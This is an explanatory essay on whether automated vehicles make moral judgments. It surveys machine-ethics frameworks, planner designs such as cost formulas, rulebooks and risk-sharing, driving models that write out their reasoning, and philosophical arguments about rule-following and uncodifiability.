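# Whether AI-guided devices such as automated vehicles can make moral judgments

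## What would it mean for a vehicle's decision to be a moral judgment?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that an AI system drives in some or all conditions. Its software continually decides when to brake, how much room to leave and whom to let go first, and those decisions can injure people, delay them or treat them unfairly. Whether any of these decisions is a moral judgment by the machine is a question in machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* distinguishes this field from the ethics of people who use machines. Machine ethics tries to give the machine itself ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the ethical dilemmas it encounters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* similarly distinguishes AI systems as objects, which are tools that people make and use, from AI systems as subjects, to which an ethics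 of their own might apply.

Much of the writing on automated vehicles concerns unavoidable crashes, where the software in effect picks a victim. Everyday driving raises moral questions far more often, though the stakes are lower. In a video of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software, for example, the car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Double solid yellow lines make it illegal to cross into the other lane, though that lane is visibly empty. The car stays behind the cyclist for a long time.

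*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with AI models on this scene and gives the reasons for and against passing. Passing would save time and spare the cyclist from being followed, but staying behind would obey the law. The cyclist's interest is more than a matter of taste, since the paper cites experiments in which cyclists felt less comfortable and more at risk when a car followed them for about 20 seconds.

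Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed the clip to 18 specialists in automated driving and added a passenger with an important meeting to reach. Only one specialist, who worked on the legal side of the field, said outright that the car should keep following. Several said that it should cross the line. These counts are less reliable than they look, because the specialists were asked what the car would do next, and those who said what it *should* do were volunteering an opinion. *CARE-Drive*, however, reports a clear majority for overtaking in later work with such experts. Some of the 18 expected the car to stay behind because engineers program such cars to obey traffic law, but thought this was the wrong thing to do. Another pointed out that British law lets a driver pass a cyclist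 who is going slower than 10 mph, so what the law allows also depends on where the road is.

### Three claims about the same decision

If someone says that an automated car's decision to stay behind a cyclist has a moral character, they may mean only that the outcome matters morally. Or they may mean that the software chose this option using moral criteria someone supplied, or that the system itself treated moral considerations as reasons. People confuse these claims and offer evidence for the weakest as if it supported the strongest.

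The outcome of the car's decision plainly matters morally. The cyclist is uneasy, the passenger may be late, and the traffic law exists to protect people who might be coming the other way. Any decision that concerns what people owe one another is a morally significant output, whatever process produced it, so the car's decision would be one even if the software had in effect chosen at random.

Whether moral criteria went into the decision depends on how the car was designed. Engineers may have programmed the planner (the part of a driving system that compares possible paths and picks one) never to cross the double line. The car then stays behind the bicycle even if nothing in the program represents the cyclist's comfort. Other designs do represent it. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a controller for this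 same scene that keeps running scores of how well the driving fits the reasons of the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. The baseline version followed the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds, while its fit with those reasons got worse over time. With a replanner added, the car overtook the cyclist and arrived in 18 seconds. The scores dipped as it passed close to the cyclist, and the policymaker's score fell further because the car had left the right-hand lane.

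In a design like that, the cyclist's interests are part of the calculation, but people put them there. Those people decided whose reasons would count and how to turn each into a number, and anyone with access to the design can check what they did.

The disputed claim is that the system itself treated moral considerations as reasons. A human driver behind the same bicycle might see the cyclist glance back nervously and take this as a reason to pass, or to drop further back. She would reconsider if the cyclist then waved her off or a child appeared at the far kerb. Does anything similar happen in the car, or is the cyclist's unease just another quantity for the software to keep within bounds, like tyre pressure?

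Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivating reasons, which move someone to act. In their interviews, Suryana and colleagues deal only with normative reasons. The cyclist's discomfort is a normative reason to pass whether or not anybody notices it, and a car can pass by luck or because an engineer foresaw the situation. Their studies rest on the theory of Meaningful Human Control, particularly its "tracking condition", which requires an automated system to respond to the human reasons relevant to its behavior. This is a sensible requirement, but a car could meet it without having reasons of its own, so meeting it would not by itself settle whether the car can make moral judgments.

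Making a moral judgment is different from having a moral character, which consists of lasting traits such as patience or honesty. An impatient driver can still judge correctly that a cyclist needs more room. Passengers might call a fleet of cars considerate because the cars always keep well back, but that behaviour alone doesn't show that any of them has made a judgment.

### Moor's four kinds of machine

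Most writers describe these differences using terms from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do. The scheme is old by the standards of AI, but Czyszczoń (2025) still asked how well it serves regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. He also imagines a program with the millennium bug, which sorts dates correctly until 2000 and incorrectly from then on. Its effects change from good to harmful even though nobody has changed its code. Almost any machine is an ethical impact agent, including every car. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the example of a kettle that can burn your hand, and say it makes little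 sense to call it an "agent".

Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples include devices that warn pilots when the ground is near and cash machines, which have to pay out the right amount. Moor (2006), *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, also includes autopilots. Moor credits such devices with "a kind of built-in virtue" that comes from hardware and programming, whereas a person's would come from habit. "Virtue" is used more loosely here than when it refers to lasting traits of character. Formosa and Ryan explain that a cash machine behaves in a way consistent with honesty, but nothing in it represents honesty. Similarly, a car may stay behind a cyclist only because its code forbids crossing a solid line, without representing any ethical reason to do so.

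Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. A well-known small-scale example is a care robot. *Robot Be Good*, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson in *Scientific American*, describes how they programmed Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the program has to balance the duties to secure the benefit of the medicine, prevent the harm of going without it, and respect the autonomy of a competent adult. Reminding the patient too often or reporting the refusal too early violates that autonomy.

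An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur, and the greatest benefit of taking it and how long before the patient loses that benefit. The program uses these figures to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated as the hours pass. It applies an ethical principle to determine when reminding the patient is better than staying silent, and it notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. A learning algorithm, not the Andersons, derived the principle from cases in which people had already determined the right answer. The principle is to challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The robot's makers acknowledge that it has only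 a few options to choose from.

Full ethical agents make ethical judgments across a wide range of situations and also have consciousness, intentionality (states of mind that are *about* something, such as beliefs) and free will. No device qualifies. Moor's example is a normal adult human, and he doubts that robots will become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if ever.

The dispute over automated vehicles is mostly about explicit ethical agents. Nobody denies that cars have ethical impact or that engineers build safety into them, and hardly anyone claims that today's cars are conscious and free. But people can agree on every fact about an explicit agent and still disagree about whether it judges. Moor describes these agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics", which sounds like taking moral considerations as reasons. The care robot's designers chose its duties,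 other people labelled the cases it learned from, and a doctor typed in the harms. One observer will say that the robot merely applies the criteria it was given, while another will say that representing a duty, and letting a weightier one override it, is already a modest form of moral judgment.

Formosa and Ryan imagine an automated vehicle that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its program treats maximising happiness as the right thing to do. In their view the vehicle makes an explicit utilitarian judgment, if a crude one, though a sceptic would say that it is only counting. They also think engineers could probably build a very simple version already.

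Moor's wording does not settle the choice between them. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) writes that an explicit ethical agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. The "as if" is a large concession, because a car might act for years as if it cared about the cyclist and still leave open whether it had ever taken the cyclist's discomfort as a reason.

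### Judging, acting and being responsible

A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action, such as the risk the action puts on someone. On the road, moral reasons are mixed with other kinds, and the same reason can support opposite actions. The specialists Suryana and colleagues interviewed named thirteen categories of reason for planning a manoeuvre, including safety, efficiency and comfort. One specialist cited safety as a reason to stay behind a cyclist, because overtaking is risky, while another cited it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it.

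A moral judgment is a decision about what one ought to do that comes from treating moral considerations as reasons. How the decision comes about matters as much as what it recommends. A program that displayed "the car ought to pass" because a table paired that sentence with a picture would not be making a moral judgment. A moral judgment can also be wrong. The legal specialist and those who wanted the car to cross the line cannot all be right about the cyclist, but each made a moral judgment.

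A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. This definition is far stricter than Moor's "ethical agent", which includes wristwatches. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, would go further and deny that anything short of a full ethical agent is an agent at all. Formosa and Ryan are less strict, defining an "artificial moral agent" as a robot or program that perceives its surroundings, makes ethical judgments on its own, and acts on them in complex and novel situations without human input at the time. Their definition is a reasonable target for engineers, but it cannot help answer whether a machine makes moral judgments, because it assumes that an artificial moral agent makes them.

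Judging, acting and being responsible are distinct, though they are easy to confuse because they normally occur together in an adult driver. The specialists who watched the clip judged what the car should do but were not controlling it. Moor likewise leaves room for a computer that only gives ethical advice. A driver may conclude that she ought to stay behind the bicycle and then squeeze past because she is late. An alarm that sounds when an aircraft flies too low acts, in the thin sense that it does something, without making a judgment.

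Judgment and responsibility can also exist without each other. A small child can see, and say, that taking someone else's turn is unfair years before adults hold her fully responsible for what she does. Moor proposes that when a robot falls short of full ethical agency, people hold it *causally* responsible, as the source of the trouble, and repair it without blaming it. A manufacturer may have to answer for a car that crowded a cyclist even though no employee ever thought about that cyclist.

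A vehicle could therefore, in principle, make a moral judgment without being a moral agent. This would happen if it based its decision on moral reasons but lacked whatever it takes to deserve blame. A proof that a car can never deserve blame would show that it is not a moral agent, but would not rule out that it can make moral judgments.

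## How does an automated vehicle decide, and where do moral considerations enter?

Whether a car bases a decision on moral reasons depends on how its software turns sensor data into driving actions. Developers build this software in three main ways. A staged system passes information through separate programs, each with its own job. An end-to-end model is a neural network trained to do the whole task without separately written stages. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs movements, and some of these models generate written reasoning before the driving action. Moral considerations can enter all three designs, sometimes as a rule that anyone can read and sometimes only as a pattern in the network's training examples.

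### The staged system

In a staged system, perception software turns the data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a bicycle 12 metres ahead moving at 15 km/h. Prediction software estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. Planning software generates and scores possible paths, and control software turns the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second.

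A moral consideration can get lost before it reaches the planner. If the perception software records a cyclist's position and speed but not that she keeps glancing back, later stages cannot take her unease into account. Still, most of the trade-offs happen in the planner, through rules such as "never cross a double solid line" or weights that determine how much one consideration counts against another.

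Take the cyclist on the narrow road again, this time with invented figures. Suppose the planner works out a cost for each option and takes the cheaper one:

cost = (probability of collision × harm) + legal penalty + 0.3 for each second of delay

The engineers have assigned a value of 10,000 to the harm of hitting a cyclist. Overtaking the cyclist breaks the law and carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a collision. Staying behind takes 24 seconds longer but lowers that chance to 1 in 20,000.

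| Option | Collision risk | Legal penalty | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Follow | 0.5 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

The car overtakes the bicycle. If an engineer raises the legal penalty from 5 to 6, the total penalty for overtaking rises to 8 and the car stays behind.

The road is the same in both versions. An engineer changed one number, which reflects a judgment about how much the law matters. With delay penalized at 0.3 per second, a penalty of 5 makes crossing the line as bad as about 17 seconds of delay, and a penalty of 6 makes it as bad as 20. By the same arithmetic, hitting the cyclist is as bad as a little over nine hours of delay. Few engineers would want to defend that figure in public, but any planner that adds harm and delay together has an exchange rate between them.

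The formula also leaves out the cyclist's discomfort at having a car behind her. If the engineer adds 0.05 per second for that, the total for following rises to 8.9 and the car overtakes again, even with the higher penalty. The engineer, or the company or regulator behind the engineer, sets the formula's terms, and the car estimates the distances and probabilities and calculates the totals. People still disagree about whether this calculation is a form of judging.

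### Ranked rules

If a vehicle weights each consideration, enough delay will outweigh any fixed penalty. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed ranking the considerations instead. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, and said its cars used the method but that their published examples were simplified.

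Each rule in a "rulebook" is a function that takes a possible future, including the movements of everyone on the road, and returns a score for how badly that future breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the length of time the car spends above it. For harm to people, the suggested score is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will still slow down as much as possible. The rules have an order of priority. One future counts as at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-priority rule less badly.

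In one of the paper's examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions outranks the rule about the line, so the car crosses. In a variation, another vehicle is coming the other way. Here Censi and colleagues make it more important to avoid a collision that would be the car's fault than one that someone else causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. That ordering is open to moral argument, since it puts fault ahead of the amount of damage. They thought that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally settle such priorities.

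A ranking gives blunter results than the cost formula in the case of the slow cyclist. Suppose both options avoid a collision. If not crossing the line outranks avoiding delay, the car follows the bicycle whether that takes 24 seconds or 40 minutes. If avoiding delay ranks higher, the car crosses the line to save a single second. Developers can soften this by giving two rules the same rank and merging them into a weighted sum, but then they must again decide how much weight each rule gets against the other. They can also leave two rules unranked, and then the rulebook permits either choice.

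The 2019 version compares outcomes as if the planner knew them, but a real planner has only probabilities. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) both try to account for this uncertainty while keeping the ranking. Uncertainty matters in the cyclist's case because, if the top rule simply compared the chances of a collision, 1 in 20,000 would beat 1 in 5,000, and the law and the passenger's meeting would not affect the choice.

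Censi and colleagues define the "behavior" they want to specify as actions and outcomes that an observer can measure, as opposed to the machine's internal states. This is sensible for an engineer because different companies can meet the same specification with different software. Under this definition, as under the tracking condition, a car could comply without having reasons of its own.

### Sharing out risk

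*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the best-known planner with an explicit theory of fairness. The planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, aims to distribute risk fairly among everyone on the road. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The planner estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. By design, the estimate leaves out age and gender. It also excludes property damage.

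The planner then applies five principles. One acts as a filter. It rules out any path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, as long as some path below that level is available. The paper illustrates this with a car behind cyclists, where overtaking is too risky and the car has to wait. The other four go into a formula:

risk cost = b × B + e × E + m × M − b × R

B is the average risk across all road users, and minimising it is the utilitarian part of the formula. E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so a low E means that people bear similar risks. M reflects the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. R discounts the risk to people who are responsible for it, such as a driver breaking traffic rules. The discount is never total, so the planner always gives some weight to a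 reckless person's safety. The letters b, e and m are the weights. In normal driving the planner adds this risk cost to costs for comfort and progress, but if no acceptable path exists, it considers only risk.

These principles can conflict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one way of passing a cyclist gives her a risk of 0.004 and the car's occupants 0.001, while swinging wider gives each side 0.003. The first option has the lower average risk, 0.0025 against 0.003, but the second is more equal, because the difference between the two sides falls from 0.003 to zero. If only these two terms count and they have equal weight, the total is 0.0055 for the first option and 0.003 for the second. The planner chooses the lower total, so it swings wider and accepts more overall risk in order to share it evenly. Geisslinger and colleagues don't claim to know whether this is right. They gave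 every principle the same weight in their tests and left the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to social consensus.

They ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks recorded for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, while pedestrians, cyclists and other road users faced noticeably less risk under the ethical one. The evidence on harm from simulated crashes was less clear. There were few crashes, and harm to other road users as a whole was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The simulations didn't test the responsibility principle, because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

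Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car passing through another driver's blind spot may have plenty of room while the other driver doesn't know it is there. They simulated 683 scenarios in which the planner minimised the car's own risk, everyone else's risk, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised the car's risk cost by about 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk did worst overall, because it exposed the car to too much risk.

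Those percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The researchers chose by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move, and, as in the Munich study, the other vehicles didn't respond to the car. When they set the uncertainty low, the car accelerated into a narrow gap in merging traffic, but when they set it higher, the car slowed and took a larger gap further back. They describe this sort of adjustment as "a form of self-reflection". The phrase overstates a change in the width of a probability distribution, although the change did make the car behave more considerately.

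### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model has no list of rules that engineers can inspect and no penalty for illegal driving that they can increase. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing such systems.

Such a model can learn by imitation. Developers show it recorded driving and adjust the network until its output resembles what the human driver did. If the recorded drivers usually cross the double line to pass a slow cyclist, the model will tend to do so too. Someone has to choose whose driving to record and which clips to discard, but no one has to specify how many seconds of delay justify crossing the line. Moral considerations enter through the data, along with the drivers' impatience and bad habits.

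Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives rewards or penalties. A penalty for crossing the line has a similar role to the 5 in the cost formula, but it is applied during training. By the time the car meets a real cyclist, the penalty has already changed the network's internal settings, and no program is calculating it.

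Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, combines these methods with checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two routes from sensors to decisions. The fast route combines camera, lidar and radar data to track objects. The slower route interprets unusual scenes using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the slower route can signal that the car should turn round or go another way, even if the lane beside it is clear. Another component predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

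Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate safety layer on the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Another AI system, the Critic, reviews driving for safety, legal compliance, smooth progress and comfortable braking, and its findings feed back into training. Moral considerations therefore enter through at least the rewards, the Critic's standards and the safety layer. Neither post gives the weights or explains how the safety layer treats a law that a careful human driver might break. If the safety layer treated the double line as absolute, it would stop the car from passing the cyclist even if the trained model favoured passing.

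Waymo says these checks distinguish its cars from pure end-to-end systems, which it says cannot meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start. The systems also have more in common than Waymo's contrast suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a foundation model (a large, general-purpose network) controls Waymo's commercial fleet, and that Waymo trains it end to end, as Tesla and Wayve do.

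### Models that write out their reasoning

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model from the chip maker NVIDIA that goes further in putting driving decisions into words. It receives camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a short explanation of what to do and why, and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. In one example, at a junction where everyone has to stop, the text gives the sign and the other traffic as the reasons for stopping, and adds that the car has to yield because two vehicles are already in the junction. The network computes the path partly from this text.

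NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with explanations attached. People labelled some, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled many more. For each segment, the labellers chose from a fixed list of driving decisions, which includes speeding up to overtake and briefly crossing a lane line to get round a hazard. They then named the things in the scene that led to the decision. The list of suggested factors includes cyclists and whether a lane line is dashed or solid, but not a cyclist's comfort, although labellers may add other factors.

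The labelling instructions contain moral choices. Human labellers must discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving. This rule could well exclude a clip of a driver crossing a double solid line to pass a bicycle, and the model would then not learn from the manoeuvre that most of the experts in the *CARE-Drive* research favoured. The instructions also tell labellers to prefer immediate causes to background conditions, and the paper criticises older datasets for vague explanations such as "due to traffic rules". Focusing on immediate causes makes the explanations more precise about what prompted a manoeuvre, but it does less to teach the model what would justify one.

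After this training, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the first, another AI model scored each written explanation from 0 to 5 on how well it matched a reference explanation. For the second, a simple program checked whether the path did what the explanation described. The third favoured paths close to a human expert's and penalised collisions and jerky movement. The model is therefore rewarded for giving a moral reason mainly when that reason already appears in the reference explanation. If the labellers never mentioned a cyclist's unease, mentioning it would not raise the model's score and might lower it.

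The car seems to make better decisions when it learns to explain them in writing. Compared with a version that produced only paths, *Alpamayo-R1* planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Separate tests are needed to determine whether a given explanation states the real cause of a decision.

NVIDIA has since developed the design into a commercial product. In August, NVIDIA (2026) listed three Alpamayo models, and the newest, Alpamayo 2 Super, is available for commercial use. According to NVIDIA, the model's written explanations help engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that the company's full driving system also includes a safety evaluator and conventional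 driving software, so the car's driving does not depend only on the model's written reasoning.

Developers can also supply moral ideas as text to a language model that has not been trained for driving. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, drew ten principles from Confucian texts, including benevolence, propriety and moderation. They wrote up 135 traffic situations in which particular principles applied. At each step of a simulated motorway drive, their program found the three situations most like the current one and gave them to a language model, which reasoned in words and chose whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The program completed 93, 86 and 72% of runs at three levels of traffic, well ahead of comparable systems. A run counted as successful if the car avoided a collision for 30 steps,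 so these rates measure safety and are little evidence of whether the car drove benevolently.

The reasons an AI model gives for its driving don't always affect how the car moves. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could steer a Toyota Corolla round a course of cones in a car park, and only GPT-6 Astra finished. The models gave a written reason with every command, but the reasons went into a log for the researchers to read, and the car would have moved the same way if they had been nonsense.

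### The dispute over crash dilemmas

Public discussion of automated vehicles has focused on a rarer kind of decision, modelled on the philosophers' trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a vehicle that cannot stop must hit pedestrians or swerve into a wall and endanger its passengers. In the Moral Machine survey, Awad and colleagues (2018) asked people in many countries whom a car should spare in such crashes. Bi and colleagues note that the survey revealed differences between cultures, but they consider studies of dilemmas an insufficient basis for policy. Such surveys also show what people prefer, which may not be what a car ought to do.

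Many engineers think the whole subject is a distraction. David Twohig, who formerly ran Waymo's work on future vehicles, told interviewers that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers don't. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports his view that developers design automated cars to always react in time, so that they never get into such a situation. Volvo's self-driving division has a similar view.

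Avoiding situations where every option causes harm is a sound design goal, but a car can't always avoid them, since it needs some distance to stop and people do step out from behind vans. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a vehicle allowed no risk of collision could not drive at all. Some engineers do discuss the problem. Censi and colleagues were building cars when they wrote that trolley problems were "something to solve in a split second", and their rulebooks rank the options even when every option is terrible.

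The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also thinks trolley cases get too much attention, but he wants to replace them with other ethical questions, such as how a car should approach a crossing or turn across traffic. These situations come up constantly, and the car's choices affect people's safety and time. The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends the dilemmas as tests of principle. If someone believes that a car should always minimise total harm, we can ask whether it should swerve into one bystander to save two people who ran into the road. The question shows what that belief commits them to, even if no car ever faces the choice.

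Keeling's point holds even if Twohig is right about how rarely such crashes will happen. Whoever sets the weights in the Munich planner has to choose between reducing total risk and sharing it more equally, and trolley cases bring out this kind of conflict. But they are a poor guide to what the weights should be, because they stipulate who will die, while a planner compares small probabilities that it may have estimated badly.

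Even ordinary driving distributes risk. In New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018), the philosopher Patrick Lin describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. It could stay in the exact centre of its lane, give the truck more room, or give the small car more room because its occupants are more vulnerable. Lin thinks all three are defensible. But giving trucks more room shifts some risk to other people, who haven't agreed to it and probably don't know about it.

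The shift is tiny for a single car, but a fleet repeats it constantly. Suppose a setting raises the chance of hitting a cyclist by 1 in 10 million each time a car passes one, and the company's cars pass a million cyclists a week. The setting will cause an average of one extra collision every ten weeks. No car will have faced a dilemma, and nobody will be able to say which collisions the setting caused. Lin adds that people forgive a human driver's panicked swerve more readily than a company's decision made in advance, a difference the law may also recognise.

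### Remote guidance

Some robotaxi decisions involve remote staff as well as the car's software. In February 2026 Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a United States Senate committee that the company's remote staff, some in the Philippines, help cars that run into difficulty. "They provide guidance. They do not drive the vehicles," he said. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that these workers can suggest a path or ask the car to use a particular lane, and the car's own system has to act on the suggestion. A separate team in the United States works with emergency services after a collision.

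Senator Ed Markey objected that people overseas might have to intervene in a split second. Waymo says they don't do this, because the software always does the driving. Remote guidance suits a car that is stuck and can wait, such as the car behind the cyclist. If a remote worker looked at the camera images and suggested using the empty lane, a person would have considered this particular cyclist and road, which an engineer setting a penalty months earlier could not do. The software would still handle the gap, the speed and the moment to pull out. Remote guidance also depends on a working connection. SlashGear links that dependence to a large power cut in San Francisco, when many robotaxis sat still in the middle of busy streets.

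## How does judging differ from following rules?

A car that stays behind a slow cyclist at a double solid line does what traffic law requires, but that alone doesn't show that it is following the law. Even if it is, it may not have judged that the law should prevail in this case. Philosophers first drew these distinctions for people, and a well-known argument that machines cannot make moral judgments depends on them.

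### Conforming, following and judging

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. He does this because an honest reputation is good for business. His behaviour conforms to a rule of honesty, but the rule doesn't guide him. He would presumably overcharge children if he could profit from it without anyone finding out.

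A car can conform to the law on double lines in the same accidental way. If it stays behind the cyclist only because its sensors underestimate the width of the road, it would stay behind her even if the road had no line. A car that detects the line and rejects every path across it comes closer to following the rule, because it might overtake if the line were dashed.

It is hard to say what following a rule involves. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil gets as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. When his teacher objects, he replies that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could give him a further rule about how to apply the first one, but the pupil could misapply that too. At some point people have to apply a rule without another rule for how to apply it. In *Virtue and Reason*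 (1979), the philosopher John McDowell discusses this example and points out that the pupil could give any number of correct answers and still go wrong later.

Road rules have the same gap. Britain's 10 mph exception for slow cyclists is very exact, yet a driver still has to decide whether it covers one whose speed varies between 9 and 11 mph. Schieman's *LAWS and the Law*, which discusses autonomous weapons, similarly argues that following the laws of war is far more demanding than people realise, because the rules are of many kinds, their terms shift in meaning, and applying one rule may require reasoning about much else.

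A driver may also be certain that a rule applies and still ask whether she should follow it. If a pedestrian collapses in her lane and the other lane is empty, the rule against crossing the line still applies, but she should cross it anyway. Engineers can foresee this case and rank avoiding a collision above staying in lane, as Censi and colleagues did in their rulebooks. The slow cyclist is a harder case because nobody is in immediate danger. The wording of the law doesn't settle whether her unease and the passenger's meeting justify breaking it, so a driver who decides either way is making a judgment.

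### The argument from uncodifiability

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser set out the argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They were writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person controlling them. Many objections to these weapons concern faults that engineers might one day fix, such as poor recognition of civilians. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection that would hold however good the technology became. In outline, it runs:

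1. Nobody can capture moral judgment in a finite set of rules.
2. A machine can only execute such rules.
3. So a machine cannot make moral judgments.

The paper's other main argument, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, doesn't depend on whether morality is codifiable.

Much of the support for the first premise comes from McDowell, who argues that a kind person must know more than "be gentle with people's feelings". Sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right, and then sparing a person's feelings would be wrong. Recognising such cases takes a sense of fairness, so kindness involves fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. McDowell concludes that no code could contain all this. However carefully someone wrote one, cases would turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

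Jonathan Dancy argues that morality doesn't depend on general principles at all. In one of his examples, he borrows a book from a friend and then learns that the friend stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but here, he says, it is no reason at all. If any consideration can lose its force or count the other way, a list of what counts for and against an action will be wrong in some cases.

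Purves, Jenkins and Strawser draw on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence from the 1960s onwards, for the claim about machines. Dreyfus denied that formal rules could reproduce skilled human behaviour. He and his brother Stuart used learning to drive as an example. A beginner changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation and often cannot state any rule for what she does.

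Purves, Jenkins and Strawser leave open what judgment requires if it isn't a matter of rules. It might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the habit of adjusting principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together. They doubt that a programmed machine could have any of these. They hold that there is a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but that other considerations could outweigh it.

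### Can anyone write moral judgment down?

Brad Hooker argues in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. People have to be able to learn this code, so it cannot be endlessly long. It consists mostly of familiar rules, such as those against killing and breaking promises, plus a rule to break the others if necessary to prevent a disaster. If Hooker is right, people can state the basic requirements of morality.

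Hooker nevertheless agrees with McDowell about how people use rules. He writes that working out whether a rule applies can take "sensitivity, imagination, interpretation, and judgment". Purves, Jenkins and Strawser cite him to support their position.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge challenge the argument more directly. In *Principled Ethics* (2006), they accept that the force of a reason can change with the circumstances, as Dancy's example suggests, but deny that this rules out principles. A principle can mention the circumstances, for instance by requiring people to return what they borrow unless the lender stole it. One objection is that the list of exceptions would be endless. McKeever and Ridge answer that people acquire moral knowledge despite having limited minds, which would be hard to explain if there were no limit to the kinds of feature that could matter. They conclude that someone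 could, in principle, list those kinds.

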